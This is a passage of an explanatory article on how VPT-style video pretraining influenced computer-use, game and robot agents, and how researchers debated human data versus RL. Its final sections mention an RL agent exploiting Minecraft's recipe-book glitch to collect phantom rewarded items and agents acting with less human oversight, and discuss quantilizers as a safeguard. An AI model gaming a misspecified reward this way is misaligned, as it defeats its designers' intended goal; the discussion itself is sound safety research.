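### How laboratories train computer-use agents

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind it as combining GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reasoning trained through RL. The model works with the buttons, menus and text fields that people see on the screen, so it doesn't need a programming interface for each website or operating system. VPT had used a mouse and keyboard partly for the same reason.

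The training order is the same as in VPT, but the foundation is a general model of language and images rather than a policy cloned from screen recordings. The description is too brief to show how much each stage contributed, or to rule out that GPT-4o's training included some video with inferred actions.

Two outside accounts describe similar training methods across the field. Standard Intelligence, which presents a competing approach in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, says that developers usually fine-tune a vision-language model on screenshots annotated by contractors, then build RL environments for particular tasks. In *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that RL has become common for agents that use graphical interfaces, but say that fine-tuning on human demonstrations remains a primary method because running enough interactive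 environments is difficult. Those demonstrations include recorded actions, and VPT's approach was supposed to reduce the need for such data.

Why could developers skip the video? A language model already knows what a "Save" button is for and roughly what booking a flight involves. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, give a useful starting figure. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters and little training in computer use, completed 4.5% of the tasks in OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop. If every task had that chance of success, an agent with 16 attempts at a task would succeed at least once with probability

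1 − 0.955^16 ≈ 52%.

The model probably fails some tasks every time, but RL has some successes to reinforce from the start, whereas VPT's agent with random weights could hardly break a log. A desktop agent's actions also help, since it can click on a point in one step, while VPT's agent had to move the mouse there gradually.

The forecast was therefore right about the order of training, as the absorption reading predicts. But AlphaGo had used the same order in 2016, so its use in computer-use agents doesn't show that developers took it from VPT. Smaller projects that did label video provide better evidence about the data source.

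### Screen recordings with inferred actions

Lu and colleagues, from the University of Hong Kong and Alibaba's Qwen team, adapted VPT's labeling method to computer tutorials. They searched YouTube for phrases such as "Excel tutorial". When at least 80% of the videos they sampled from a channel were suitable, they included all of the channel's videos. This produced 55,000 videos, or about 10,000 hours. They then used a small network that detects mouse cursors to pick out 7,377 hours in which somebody was using a computer rather than, for example, presenting slides.

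Their inverse dynamics model (IDM) works in two steps. It first finds each action in the video and classifies it as a click, a scroll, typing or something else. The team trained this part on 154 hours of recordings with logged mouse and keyboard events. A second network then works out the details, such as where the user clicked or what they typed. Finally, GPT-5 used the screenshots and the transcript to write a short explanation of each action's purpose. The team processed 39,000 videos this way and obtained 1.52 million steps.

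The labels were much rougher than VPT's. On recordings held back from training, the first network found 70% of actions overall but only 8% of single key presses, which often leave little trace on the screen. When people checked 500 of the second network's predictions on new YouTube videos, they judged 66% to be right. The first network also found about 70% of actions on new YouTube videos, so the two together probably find and correctly describe only about

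0.70 × 0.66 ≈ 46%

of what users do.

Training on these labels still helped. After fine-tuning on human demonstrations alone, Qwen2.5-VL completed 9.3% of the tasks (about 34) in OSWorld-Verified, a cleaned-up version of the test. When it was trained on the labeled video before the same demonstrations, it completed 14.1% with a limit of 20 steps per task and 15.8% (about 58 tasks) with a limit of 50. The model trained only on demonstrations gained nothing from the extra steps. With half of the video, the 50-step score was 13.3%, so more video helped.

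The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the inferred actions. The demonstration stage used 8 billion tokens, and the video stage added about 26 billion more, including GPT-5's explanations. Some of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-5's reasoning or from longer training. A version trained on the same videos without the explanations would help separate these effects.

Standard Intelligence, a small company in San Francisco, followed VPT's plan more closely and on a much larger scale. It paid contractors to record 40,000 hours of computer use along with their actions, trained an IDM on these recordings, and used it to label 11 million hours of screen video, about 157 times as much as VPT's policy trained on. The company trained its model, FDM-1, on part of this video to predict the next key press or mouse movement, without starting from a language model.

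The company changed two things that had limited VPT. First, VPT's agent could look back over only 6.4 seconds, which is far too short for office work. FDM-1 uses a new video encoder that fits 1 hour and 40 minutes of video into a million tokens. Second, the company's IDM first labels the actions it is most confident about, then uses them to work out the rest, instead of labeling every action at once. This is useful for commands such as "copy", which may change nothing on the screen until the user pastes the text.

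Standard Intelligence also compared models trained on contractors' recordings with models trained on video with inferred actions, which the VPT team had not done. It tested both on six kinds of task, with 5,000 attempts per task at each stage of training. The models trained on inferred actions did better at hitting targets with the mouse, remembering symbols and operating menus. Those trained on contractors' recordings improved faster at typing and remembering words, and the company suspects that errors in the IDM's labels were responsible.

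If the continuity reading is right, the two kinds of data should be about equally useful, which seems to hold for the mouse but not for the keyboard. However, the two datasets contained different videos, and the training runs on contractor data ended early because the model had begun to repeat the same recordings. A better test would be to train two models on the same recordings, one with the true actions and one with the actions the IDM predicted.

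FDM-1 can shape a gear in the 3D design program Blender and look for bugs in a mock banking app. After fine-tuning on less than an hour of driving data, it used the arrow keys to steer a real car around a block in San Francisco. The company reports results on its own tests rather than on a shared benchmark such as OSWorld, so its results don't show whether FDM-1 is better than agents built on language models.

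Liu and colleagues used inverse dynamics in another way, as a training exercise instead of a labeling tool. They split 18,000 recorded sessions on Windows and Mac computers into 320,000 examples, each with a screenshot s_t, the action a_t and the next screenshot s_{t+1}. They then trained a model that can produce both text and images to reduce

L = L_forward + λ · L_inverse, where L_inverse = −log p(a_t | s_t, s_{t+1}).

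L_forward measures the model's error in predicting the next screenshot from the current one and the action, and λ sets the balance between the two training tasks. The model learned to follow instructions only after this training.

The extra stage raised scores on AgentNetBench, which tests individual steps of desktop tasks, by 2.3 to 6.2 percentage points. On two phone benchmarks, it added less than one point. The 6.2-point gain came from a model that the team had fine-tuned only on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The benchmark uses Windows and Mac, so the extra stage had given that model practice with the systems in the test. When both stages used the same 18,000 sessions, the score still rose from 67.1% to 69.5%. That gain can't have come from new recordings, although the model did train for longer.

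### Other video games

Some players, particularly those who try to finish games as fast as possible, show a picture of their controller in a corner of the video, with each button lighting up as they press it. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) got its action labels from these displays instead of inferring them from the gameplay. The project came from NVIDIA and several universities, and some of its researchers had worked on MineDojo.

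They collected 71,000 hours of such video. A program located the on-screen controller by comparing each video with about 300 templates, and a network trained on 8 million artificial examples identified the button presses and joystick positions. On recordings with known inputs, the network got 96% of button states right and accounted for 84% of the variation in joystick positions. The team hid the on-screen controller from the policy, which could otherwise have learned to copy it. They also removed stretches in which the player was mostly idle, because their early models, like VPT's, did nothing too often. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games.

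The team trained a policy on this collection by behavioral cloning, then tested whether its skills would carry over to a new game. They left one game out of pretraining, fine-tuned the policy on a limited amount of play from that game, and trained a second network from random weights on the same play. Pretraining improved the completion rate by an average of 10% in a game with a fixed overhead view and 25% in a 3D action game. These are relative gains, so a 25% improvement would raise a completion rate of 40% to 50%.

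In the 3D game, the benefit also depended on the task. With 30 hours of play from the new game, pretraining improved combat by 52% and navigation by 25%, but it improved tasks that relied on the game's own rules by only 5%. Like STEVE-1's range of goals, this transfer fits poorly with the continuity reading. But the experiment covered only two games, and the gains were largest for skills that many games share.

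*NitroGen* can only use games whose players display a controller, which excludes most strategy games and others played with a keyboard. Those games may still need an IDM, though perhaps not a new one for each game. *Generalist-IDM-1B*, from open-world-agents, uses a single model to infer keyboard and mouse actions across PC games. Its developers trained it on 267 hours from 29 games, an average of about nine hours per game.

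*ASH* (Schneider, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used no human action labels. Its agents played *Pokémon Emerald* and *The Legend of Zelda: The Minish Cap* by watching the screen and pressing buttons. The IDM learned from the agents' own play, as with Mirror in Minecraft, but the team used it to label YouTube videos, as the VPT team had.

Four copies of the agent play at once. If any of them goes 20 minutes without reaching a new "key moment" (a scene that appears in many players' videos), all four stop. The system searches a collection of 22,000 Pokémon videos or 17,000 Zelda videos for footage that resembles what the agents have just seen. It retrains the IDM on the agents' recent play and some random button presses, labels the retrieved videos, and trains the policy to imitate them. The agents then continue from where they stopped.

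The loop resembles Torabi and colleagues' from 2018. The task is easier here than in Minecraft because the games have only a few buttons, and each often does the same thing in different places. In one Pokémon run, the IDM's accuracy on the four direction buttons rose from 60% to 81%. The researchers left out the A and B buttons because their effects often look the same on the screen.

After eight hours of play, ASH's agents had reached an average of 11.2 out of 12 milestones in Pokémon and 9.9 in Zelda. The best other method averaged 9.3 and 7.8, according to the paper's summary. According to another passage, no other method got past milestone 8 in Pokémon or 6 in Zelda, which is inconsistent with those averages. ASH is ahead in both versions, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The researchers also trained ASH only three times for each game, and the four agents in a run shared one policy.

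The researchers also tested VPT's method, giving it the best IDM that ASH had produced and 400 hours of hand-picked video. It still stopped making progress when the game introduced unfamiliar areas or rules. At the entrance to a castle in Zelda, for example, it began pressing buttons at random and never got out. ASH also struggled there, but recovered after retraining on relevant videos. Finding the right video matters a lot in a long game, since only 8% of randomly chosen Pokémon videos were relevant to the agent's situation, compared with 94% of those ASH retrieved.

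The table compares how these projects got their action labels and what training followed.

| System | Video | Source of action labels | Training after the first round of cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | About 70,000 hours of Minecraft | IDM trained on contractors' play | More cloning, then RL |
| VideoAgentTrek | 39,000 computer tutorials | IDM trained on logged computer use | Fine-tuning on human demonstrations |
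| FDM-1 | Part of an 11-million-hour collection | IDM trained on 40,000 hours from contractors | Fine-tuning for driving |
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours from over 1,000 games | Controllers shown on the screen | Fine-tuning on a new game |
| ASH | Selected from 22,000 Pokémon and 17,000 Zelda videos | IDM trained on the agents' own play | More cloning whenever an agent got stuck |

None of the four newer projects trained its agent with RL. Magne and colleagues leave it to future work, and Schneider and colleagues avoid it because it would require writing rewards for every part of a long game. So the projects that used VPT's kind of data left out its final training stage, RL. OpenAI's computer-use agent did use RL, but it started from a different kind of model. A project that used RL to improve a model such as FDM-1 would be a better test of the forecast.

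### Robots

The method is harder to apply to robots than to games and computers. A Minecraft player and a Minecraft agent press the same keys, so every video has a correct set of labels, even if nobody recorded them. But a person picking up a cup isn't sending commands to a robot arm, so the video has no correct commands for an IDM to recover.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Robot Learning via Separate Forward and Inverse Dynamics Pretraining*, trained an IDM that generates its own labels. It takes two frames about a second apart and represents the change between them with a limited set of codes. A second network then uses the codes to predict what the later frame contains. The codes can't hold all the information in the picture, which encourages the IDM to encode mainly what moved. This lets it learn from videos of people as well as robots. The team separately trained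 a video model to predict what will happen next and connected it to the IDM. They then used robot recordings to train a small additional network to turn the codes into commands.

The resulting system succeeded in 81.3% of tests on a real robot. In CALVIN, a simulated test that gives a robot five instructions in a row, the system completed 4.51 on average, up to 4.2% more than earlier methods. It therefore made good use of video without action labels, but still needed robot recordings to learn how to move.

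Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Move Before Learning to Do*, pretrained a model on a robot arm's own movements instead of human video. The arm moved around by itself for 30 hours, pushing and knocking over objects, while they recorded its commands. The model first trained as an IDM on these recordings, then learned to follow instructions from a small number of human demonstrations. In simulation, where the first stage used recordings of unrelated tasks instead of random movement, the model did 10 percentage points better than behavioral cloning alone. When the researchers disturbed the camera on the real robot, the model still succeeded 25% of the time, while models pretrained on far larger datasets failed every time.

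Both projects used the idea that inferring actions is easier than choosing them, but neither could simply label internet video with commands and train an agent to imitate the labeled behavior, as the VPT team had done.

### Language models that play Minecraft by writing code

Other researchers got language models to play Minecraft without training a policy for the game. In 2023, a team that included six of MineDojo's researchers published Voyager, in which a language model wrote programs for Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library that controls Minecraft characters. Voyager kept setting itself new tasks and saved the programs that worked for reuse, so it could improve without changing the model's weights. Voyager and similar systems got as far as diamond tools, but the published results were mostly limited to the ordinary Minecraft world.

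In October 2026, Faldor and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that four agents running Gemini 4 Argon had killed the Ender Dragon, whose defeat completes the game. The MineDojo team had listed this as one of its most ambitious goals. The agents started with nothing in a randomly generated world on Easy difficulty. They received only one paragraph of instructions about the game, which stated the goal and left them to decide how to share the work. They also had general instructions to check their results, build reusable tools and keep notes.

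Like Voyager, the agents used Mineflayer. An agent might write a program to walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. It then received a text report with its position, health and inventory, or an error message. Half of the programs ran for longer than 33.5 seconds, in which time VPT's agent would have had to make

33.5 × 20 = 670

decisions with the mouse and keyboard.

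The agents divided up the work in the game's chat and opened a portal to the Nether within two hours. Later they had to find an underground stronghold. In Minecraft, an item called an Eye of Ender flies toward the nearest stronghold when a player throws it. One agent threw two from different places, p_1 and p_2, and measured their directions, u_1 and u_2. It then found where the two paths would cross by solving

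p_1 + t_1 · u_1 = p_2 + t_2 · u_2

for the distances t_1 and t_2. The answer was 43 meters from the room they were looking for.

Killing the dragon took nearly 14 hours of the run's 27 hours and 14 minutes, mostly because crystals on top of ten tall pillars kept restoring its health. About 21 hours into the run, one agent found that the agents could reach the crystals by stacking dirt beside the pillars. They destroyed all ten crystals in less than five hours and killed the dragon 39 minutes later. The run involved 605 deaths and 2,783 programs, more than a fifth of which ended in an error. At Google's introductory prices, the model use would have cost about $520.

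This was a much longer task than making a diamond pickaxe, but it tested different abilities. Mineflayer gave the agents exact information about nearby blocks, including those hidden behind rock, and about the dragon's internal state. A plugin also found routes around obstacles. The agents never had to recognize a tree, hold down a button or drag an item across a menu, skills that VPT had learned from video. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that playing from the screen with a mouse and keyboard remains much harder. They also note that Gemini already knew a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer, so it didn't have to discover the order of the steps.

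A single run can prove that something is possible, and the server's log shows that the dragon died. The run was also the team's first attempt, so they didn't pick it from a series of failures. But it is weak evidence of how often the agents would succeed. The chance of succeeding on the first attempt equals the true success rate, so one success gives reasonable grounds, at the usual 95% level, to rule out only rates below 5%.

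Two hobby projects had recently reported killing the dragon with other models, which makes it less likely that the Gemini result was a fluke. One gave Claude Opus 5 a set of 37 ready-made Minecraft tools and played on Normal difficulty. The other played on Peaceful difficulty in a fixed world known from speedruns. Neither project repeats the Gemini experiment, because both agents had help that the Gemini agents lacked.

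Schneider and colleagues' experiments suggest that these agents may depend heavily on a convenient interface. They gave Claude Opus 5 a Voyager-style skill library but made it play Pokémon and Zelda from screen images by pressing buttons. It often lost track of its task, got stuck, and made less progress than ASH.

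## How researchers interpreted the results

Both 2022 teams presented their work as an alternative to training agents from scratch, but they disagreed about what an agent should take from the internet. Later writers have debated how capable human data can make an agent.

### What the two teams claimed

Baker and colleagues wrote that they had extended internet-scale pretraining from text and images to domains that require a sequence of decisions, such as robotics, games and computer use. They noted that reinforcement learning (RL) is the usual method when no large set of labeled recordings exists, but that it can be very inefficient when rewards are hard to find. Video lets a model learn to act during pretraining, so its habits can serve as "extremely effective exploration priors for RL". A prior here is what a learner already expects or tends to do before it starts practicing.

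The VPT researchers thought that models trained to generate video, or to match it with text as MineCLIP does, would only give an agent a useful way to represent what it sees. They underestimated such models, because learning to generate video greatly improved Dreamer 4's cloned policy, and Mirror used generated video as its plan. But video models don't output key presses, so both systems needed another way to learn the controls.

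Baker and colleagues also suggested that predicting people's actions may be a better way to learn about video in general, even for a task such as explaining what is happening in a clip. What matters most in a scene tends to affect what a person does next, so a model that predicts actions well should have to detect it. They left this idea for future work. The diamond agent that attacked a villager instead of a tree trunk points to a weakness in it. A model only has to detect cues that usually accompany an action, and leaves overhead may be enough to predict chopping.

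MineDojo criticized earlier agents more broadly. Fan and colleagues wrote that agents for games such as Atari and Go typically learn from a blank slate, in isolated worlds with human-designed goals, and therefore fail to generalize. They argued that a general agent needs an environment with unlimited goals, a large store of prior knowledge, and an architecture flexible enough to use both. They contrasted agents that stop improving once they have mastered a narrow environment with evolution, which has kept producing new forms of life for billions of years because the Earth is so varied.

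The criticism fits agents that learned a single game from its score, but it fits Go less well, since the original AlphaGo began by imitating human players. Fan and colleagues wrote that AlphaStar, too, learned from human demonstrations, and they put VPT in the same category, pretraining for better policies. They put earlier work closer to their own in a different category, learned reward functions, which is why they called VPT complementary. Their classification supports the continuity reading because it makes VPT a successor to AlphaStar. The two teams were also in contact, and Fan and colleagues thanked Jeff Clune, one of VPT's authors, for feedback in the MineDojo paper.

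### Reactions in 2022

Some readers thought the choice of game was unimportant. In a thread under Slashdot's *openai has trained a neural network to competently play minecraft*, one commenter wrote that the real news was that the researchers had "trained it to learn from random internet videos". Popular Science's *Why researchers are teaching AI to play Minecraft* reported researchers' hopes that such work might one day help produce self-driving vehicles and virtually unlimited renewable energy, though the VPT experiments provide no evidence about energy.

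In another online discussion, a reader was impressed by how many kinds of training the team had stacked. The reader thought such models could apparently learn anything with enough scale, but only in domains with a lot of data.

Others argued about how good the agent was. One commentator wrote that VPT played Minecraft as well as expert humans. An organizer of the BASALT contest strongly disagreed and asked whether the commentator expected somebody to win the contest's Blue Sky award by fine-tuning VPT. The commentator narrowed the claim to crafting diamond tools and put the chance of a winner that year at about 20%, or 60% with unlimited computing and another year of research. The organizer also doubted that VPT was good at planning, as opposed to memorizing the most common human strategies.

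No agent in the contest reached human level, which supported the organizer's view. Entrants had very little computing power, so the results don't show that VPT could never have learned to plan. But the pretrained policy clearly did not make the four tasks easy.

### The argument for absorption

The absorption reading depends on four claims:

1. Exploration was the main obstacle for agents in open-ended worlds.
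2. Human data removed this obstacle.
3. RL still added abilities that a policy trained only on data lacked.
4. The same order of training suits other domains.

#### Exploration as the obstacle

In the DreamerV3 paper, Hafner and colleagues emphasized a different obstacle, which was that RL algorithms are hard to apply widely because researchers have to tune them for each new problem. DreamerV3 found diamonds without human data, using the same settings as on every other task. If a better algorithm can do this, a lack of human examples may not have been what held agents back.

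A defender of absorption can reply that DreamerV3's easier controls and faster mining made the search much smaller, so exploration could still be the main obstacle in VPT's version of the task. But this means that the difficulty of exploration depends on the controls and the algorithm, so the VPT experiment can't establish that exploration is the main obstacle for agents in general.

#### What human data made possible

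The reader who said that such results need a lot of data had a good objection to the second claim. Few activities have as much footage as Minecraft, which is one of the most filmed games in the world. Baker and colleagues estimated that they could collect more than a million hours of video.

Dreamer 4 provides a partial reply. It learned from far less data than VPT, as Hafner and colleagues emphasize on the project's website. At the $20 an hour that OpenAI paid, its 2,541 hours of contractors' play would cost about

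2,541 × $20 ≈ $51,000.

So a company could buy enough demonstrations for some tasks that nobody has put on YouTube. This works best when ordinary people can do the task on a computer. Demonstrations of surgery would be much more expensive, and a company can't buy demonstrations of something nobody knows how to do.

Human data made reinforcement learning's first successes much more likely, but much of the exploration remained. VPT's agent still needed a great deal of practice, and it never learned to smelt iron without additional behavioral cloning on early-game play.

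#### What RL added

A critic could say that RL only brought out abilities the policy already had. Baker and colleagues thought the pretrained policy might have some hidden ability to smelt iron. The skills they singled out in the finished agent were familiar to human players, and the offline version of Mirror found diamonds without RL.

However, a skill that almost never appears isn't much use, and RL made crafting iron pickaxes routine. OpenAI's announcement described RL as a powerful way to reach high performance when people can specify a reward. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 without human data, but they describe a similar role for RL in language models, where it improves on what the pretraining data demonstrates.

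The third claim is therefore true if having an ability means doing something reliably. If it means knowing something that wasn't in the videos, the VPT results don't support the claim, because nobody measured what the policy could do with iron ore and a furnace before RL.

#### The order of training

Developers of computer-use agents train in this order, but some researchers think it is the wrong one. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) argues that models which first learn to predict human text don't learn to reason generally, and that developers should train models with reward from the start. The researchers tested this by giving language models simple problems, such as printing and sorting, in obscure programming languages. The models could easily solve the same problems in Python or Java but struggled with the unfamiliar syntax, with OpenAI's o1 doing best.

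That result is weaker evidence against pretraining before RL than it looks, because o1, the best model in the test, was trained in that order by OpenAI. Since o1 dates from 2024, the scores are also of little use for judging current models. And finding a weakness in pretrained models doesn't show that a model trained on reward from the start would do better.

*RLP* (2025) provides more direct evidence that RL can come earlier. Its method has a model write down some reasoning, c, before it predicts the next word of an ordinary text. The reward is how much the reasoning helped:

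r = log p(next word | text so far, c) − log p(next word | text so far).

If thinking first raises the probability of the right word from 20% to 40%, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. Nobody has to write a reward for each task, because the text contains the answer. The method raised a small Qwen model's average on eight mathematics and science tests by 19%, and the advantage remained after the versions trained with and without it went through the same later training. It raised a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model's average from 42.81% to 61.32%.

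But both models had already learned to predict a great deal of text before this RL began. *RLP* makes the border between the stages less clear, though plain prediction still comes first. The absorption reading is compatible with this, as long as its supporters don't insist that RL come only at the end.

### Later views on priors and experience

Two essays published in April 2025 drew very different lessons from the history of RL. Neither mentions VPT, but both discuss the kind of role that human data played in it.

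In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, divided RL into an algorithm, an environment and priors, and argued that the field had spent decades on the algorithm and neglected the other two. OpenAI's early plan was to turn games and the internet into environments and solve them with good RL algorithms. This produced strong agents for the game Dota and for a robotic hand, but it never came close to solving computer use, and skills from one domain didn't transfer to another. In Yao's account, the missing part was priors, which language pretraining eventually provided.

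Yao's position sounds similar to the VPT team's, but Yao had a different prior in mind. Yao wrote that language pretraining was less helpful for controlling computers and playing video games because they are further from internet text. VPT addressed this gap by pretraining on video of people playing, while Yao proposed letting an agent reason in words before acting. An agent that Yao had built for text-based games needed millions of steps of RL to improve at a single game and couldn't carry its skills to the next. By contrast, a person in a new dungeon can think that it looks dangerous, that a weapon would help, and that a locked chest may contain one.

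Yao explains the value of priors with a puzzle about boxes. If one of two boxes contains $1 million, a random choice is worth $500,000 on average. With N boxes it is worth

$1,000,000 / N,

which approaches nothing as somebody adds empty boxes. Letting an agent think adds an enormous number of such boxes, since most possible thoughts are useless. Thinking therefore only pays if the agent already tends to have useful thoughts, and it gets this tendency from language pretraining. VPT's agent faced the same problem with key presses, where almost every random sequence fails to break a log.

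The essay supports the absorption reading on the order of training, though Yao argues from experience and reports no new experiments. Yao overstates two points. The first is the suggestion that with the right priors and environment, the algorithm may be the most trivial part of RL. VPT's agent had been pretrained, yet it stalled at crafting tables when the team removed the KL penalty. Yao also writes that nobody used to pay attention to priors, but AlphaGo had started from human games in 2016, and Scientific American's *AI Takes on Popular Minecraft Game in Machine-Learning Contest* describes the MineRL contest, held three years before VPT, as an attempt to use imitation to "bootstrap" learning.

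Silver and Sutton (2025), who had co-written *Reward is enough* with two others, were more worried about what is lost by training on human data. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* describes an era of simulation, in which RL mastered games with clear rewards but not open-ended problems, followed by an era of human data, which produced much more general systems. Silver and Sutton agree with the VPT team that priors from human data reduced the need for exploration, but they argue that training on human examples and judgments also limits agents to what people already know. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on real consequences. For example, a health assistant would learn from a user's resting heart rate instead of an expert's opinion of its advice.

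Silver and Sutton's main example still begins with human data. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. Its RL algorithm then generated another 100 million, or about 1,000 for each human proof. By comparison, VPT's agent practiced for about 3.3 hours for each hour of video. Silver and Sutton also note that experience and human data aren't exact opposites, and they expect the next era to keep the breadth of the present one. They disagree with Yao largely about which ingredient now limits progress.

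VPT is a poor test of the ceiling. Its agent beat the contractors at making iron pickaxes, so human data did not limit it to their level of reliability. But people had specified the whole route to diamonds for it, and it isn't known to have discovered anything new about the game. Silver set a higher standard in a talk in Heidelberg later in 2025. Physics World reported him as saying that AI's deepest question is "how it can learn for itself to solve problems", and that giving AI human knowledge doesn't answer this.

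Some commentators go further and regard human data as a temporary aid. In their view, researchers begin with imitation, add RL, and eventually drop the imitation, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. DeepSeek's R1-Zero seems to be a step in that direction, because it learned to reason through RL without first copying worked solutions. But it started as a language model that had already learned to imitate a vast amount of human text, which is a larger use of imitation than the step it skipped.

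A third comparison came from a textbook. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long overview whose December 2025 version covers Dreamer 4, calls that agent's training "similar in spirit to LLMs", or large language models. Both start with prediction on a large dataset, continue with training on particular tasks, and finish with RL. Murphy also points out a difference, which is that a language model is its own world model. When it calculates

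p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t),

it both predicts how a text will continue and chooses what to write. A Minecraft agent needs two separate predictions for this:

π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t) and p(o_{t+1} | o_1, …, o_t, a_t).

A policy chooses an action, and a world model predicts what the game will show afterward. VPT learned only a policy, so it had no explicit way to simulate an action before taking it. Dreamer 4 learned both, so Hafner and colleagues could train it with reinforcement learning without letting it play the game. In this respect Dreamer 4 is closer than VPT to how language models are trained, although the scale of VPT's web data was more like a language model's.

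### Predictor or goal-seeking agent

The two routes also suggest different kinds of very capable AI. A predictor produces whatever is likely to come next, while a goal-seeking agent chooses actions for their effects. VPT started as a predictor and later became, to a large extent, a goal-seeking agent.

After behavioral cloning, the policy had no assigned goal. Baker and colleagues wrote that "we cannot ask the model to perform specific tasks". Its play still looked purposeful over short periods. For example, it held down the attack button until a log broke, but it did this because it was imitating human players. Reinforcement learning then gave it the goal of obtaining a list of rewarded items.

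A simplified case shows how the KL penalty combined the two. Suppose the agent makes a single choice, and action a earns a reward r(a). The policy that gets the most reward after subtracting VPT's penalty is

π(a) = ρ · π_0(a) / (c − r(a)),

where π_0 is the pretrained policy, ρ is the strength of the penalty, and c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every action earns the same reward, the result is exactly π_0, and the agent goes on behaving like a human player. But suppose there is an action that people take once in 1,000 times, and it earns one point while everything else earns nothing. With ρ = 0.2, where VPT's training began, the best policy takes that action about 80% of the time. With ρ = 0.027, where training ended, it does so about 97% of the time. A real game involves thousands of connected choices, so these figures are only illustrative. They show that a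 policy can stay human-like where the reward is indifferent and become strongly goal-seeking where it isn't.

A cloned policy would exploit the recipe-book glitch only about as often as players do, which is presumably almost never. But an RL agent that comes across the glitch is rewarded for repeating it, because the reward function counts phantom items as real.

Developers can also give a predictor a goal without RL. STEVE-1 and Pan-1 learned to predict what a player trying to reach a particular result would do, so a user could choose the result. Such an agent pursues goals the way people in its data do. It has less reason to look for strange shortcuts, but it also has no built-in way to find a better method than theirs. The hybrid therefore shows that developers can start with a predictor and choose how far to train it towards being an agent, but it doesn't settle which of the two capable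 AI will be.

Each route has its own risks. Baker and colleagues warn that pretraining on internet data can lead a model to copy inappropriate behavior. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that these agents may be harder to interpret if they move away from human ways of thinking. They hope people can correct a bad reward as problems appear, but don't promise this will always work.

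### Using VPT to build a quantilizer

Soon after OpenAI's announcement, a reader asked online whether VPT would be useful for experiments with quantilizers. A quantilizer is a proposed compromise between imitating people and pursuing a goal as hard as possible. It starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take, and ranks the options by expected reward. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities from the base distribution. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the best tenth of what a person might do.

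This limits how far it can depart from human behavior. For every action,

π_q(a) ≤ π_0(a) / q,

so with q = 0.1 no action becomes more than ten times as likely as before. If C(a) is the harm an action does, which the designers may not know how to measure, then

average of C under π_q ≤ (1/q) × average of C under π_0.

In the earlier example, the probability of the action that people take once in 1,000 times could rise to at most 1%, compared with about 97% for the policy trained with VPT's final penalty. The penalty discourages large changes but doesn't cap them.

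A quantilizer can only select from behavior that its base policy already produces. This limits what it could do with VPT, which otherwise seems a natural choice of base because it approximates what people do in an open-ended world. The pretrained policy made 0.19 crafting tables an hour. If no game had more than one, 19% of hour-long games would contain a table, and a quantilizer that picked from the best tenth of games would always get one. The policy made no tools in 2,500 games, so getting a tool would probably require q, the fraction of games the quantilizer picks from, to be below 1/2,500. The guarantee would then allow more than 2,500 times the harm of ordinary human play. Selecting individual key presses instead of whole games doesn't avoid the problem, because the factor of 1/q could apply at each of the 12,000 decisions in a ten-minute game.

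Nobody appears to have published a quantilizer built on VPT. Researchers have tested the idea in simpler settings, using versions of MountainCar, a simulated hopping robot and a pinball game. In each, the reward given to the agent differed from the one its designers wanted. The quantilizing agent avoided exploiting the difference and earned more of the intended reward than agents trained by imitation or ordinary RL. Minecraft's recipe-book glitch would allow a similar test, since researchers could count the phantom items each kind of agent collects.
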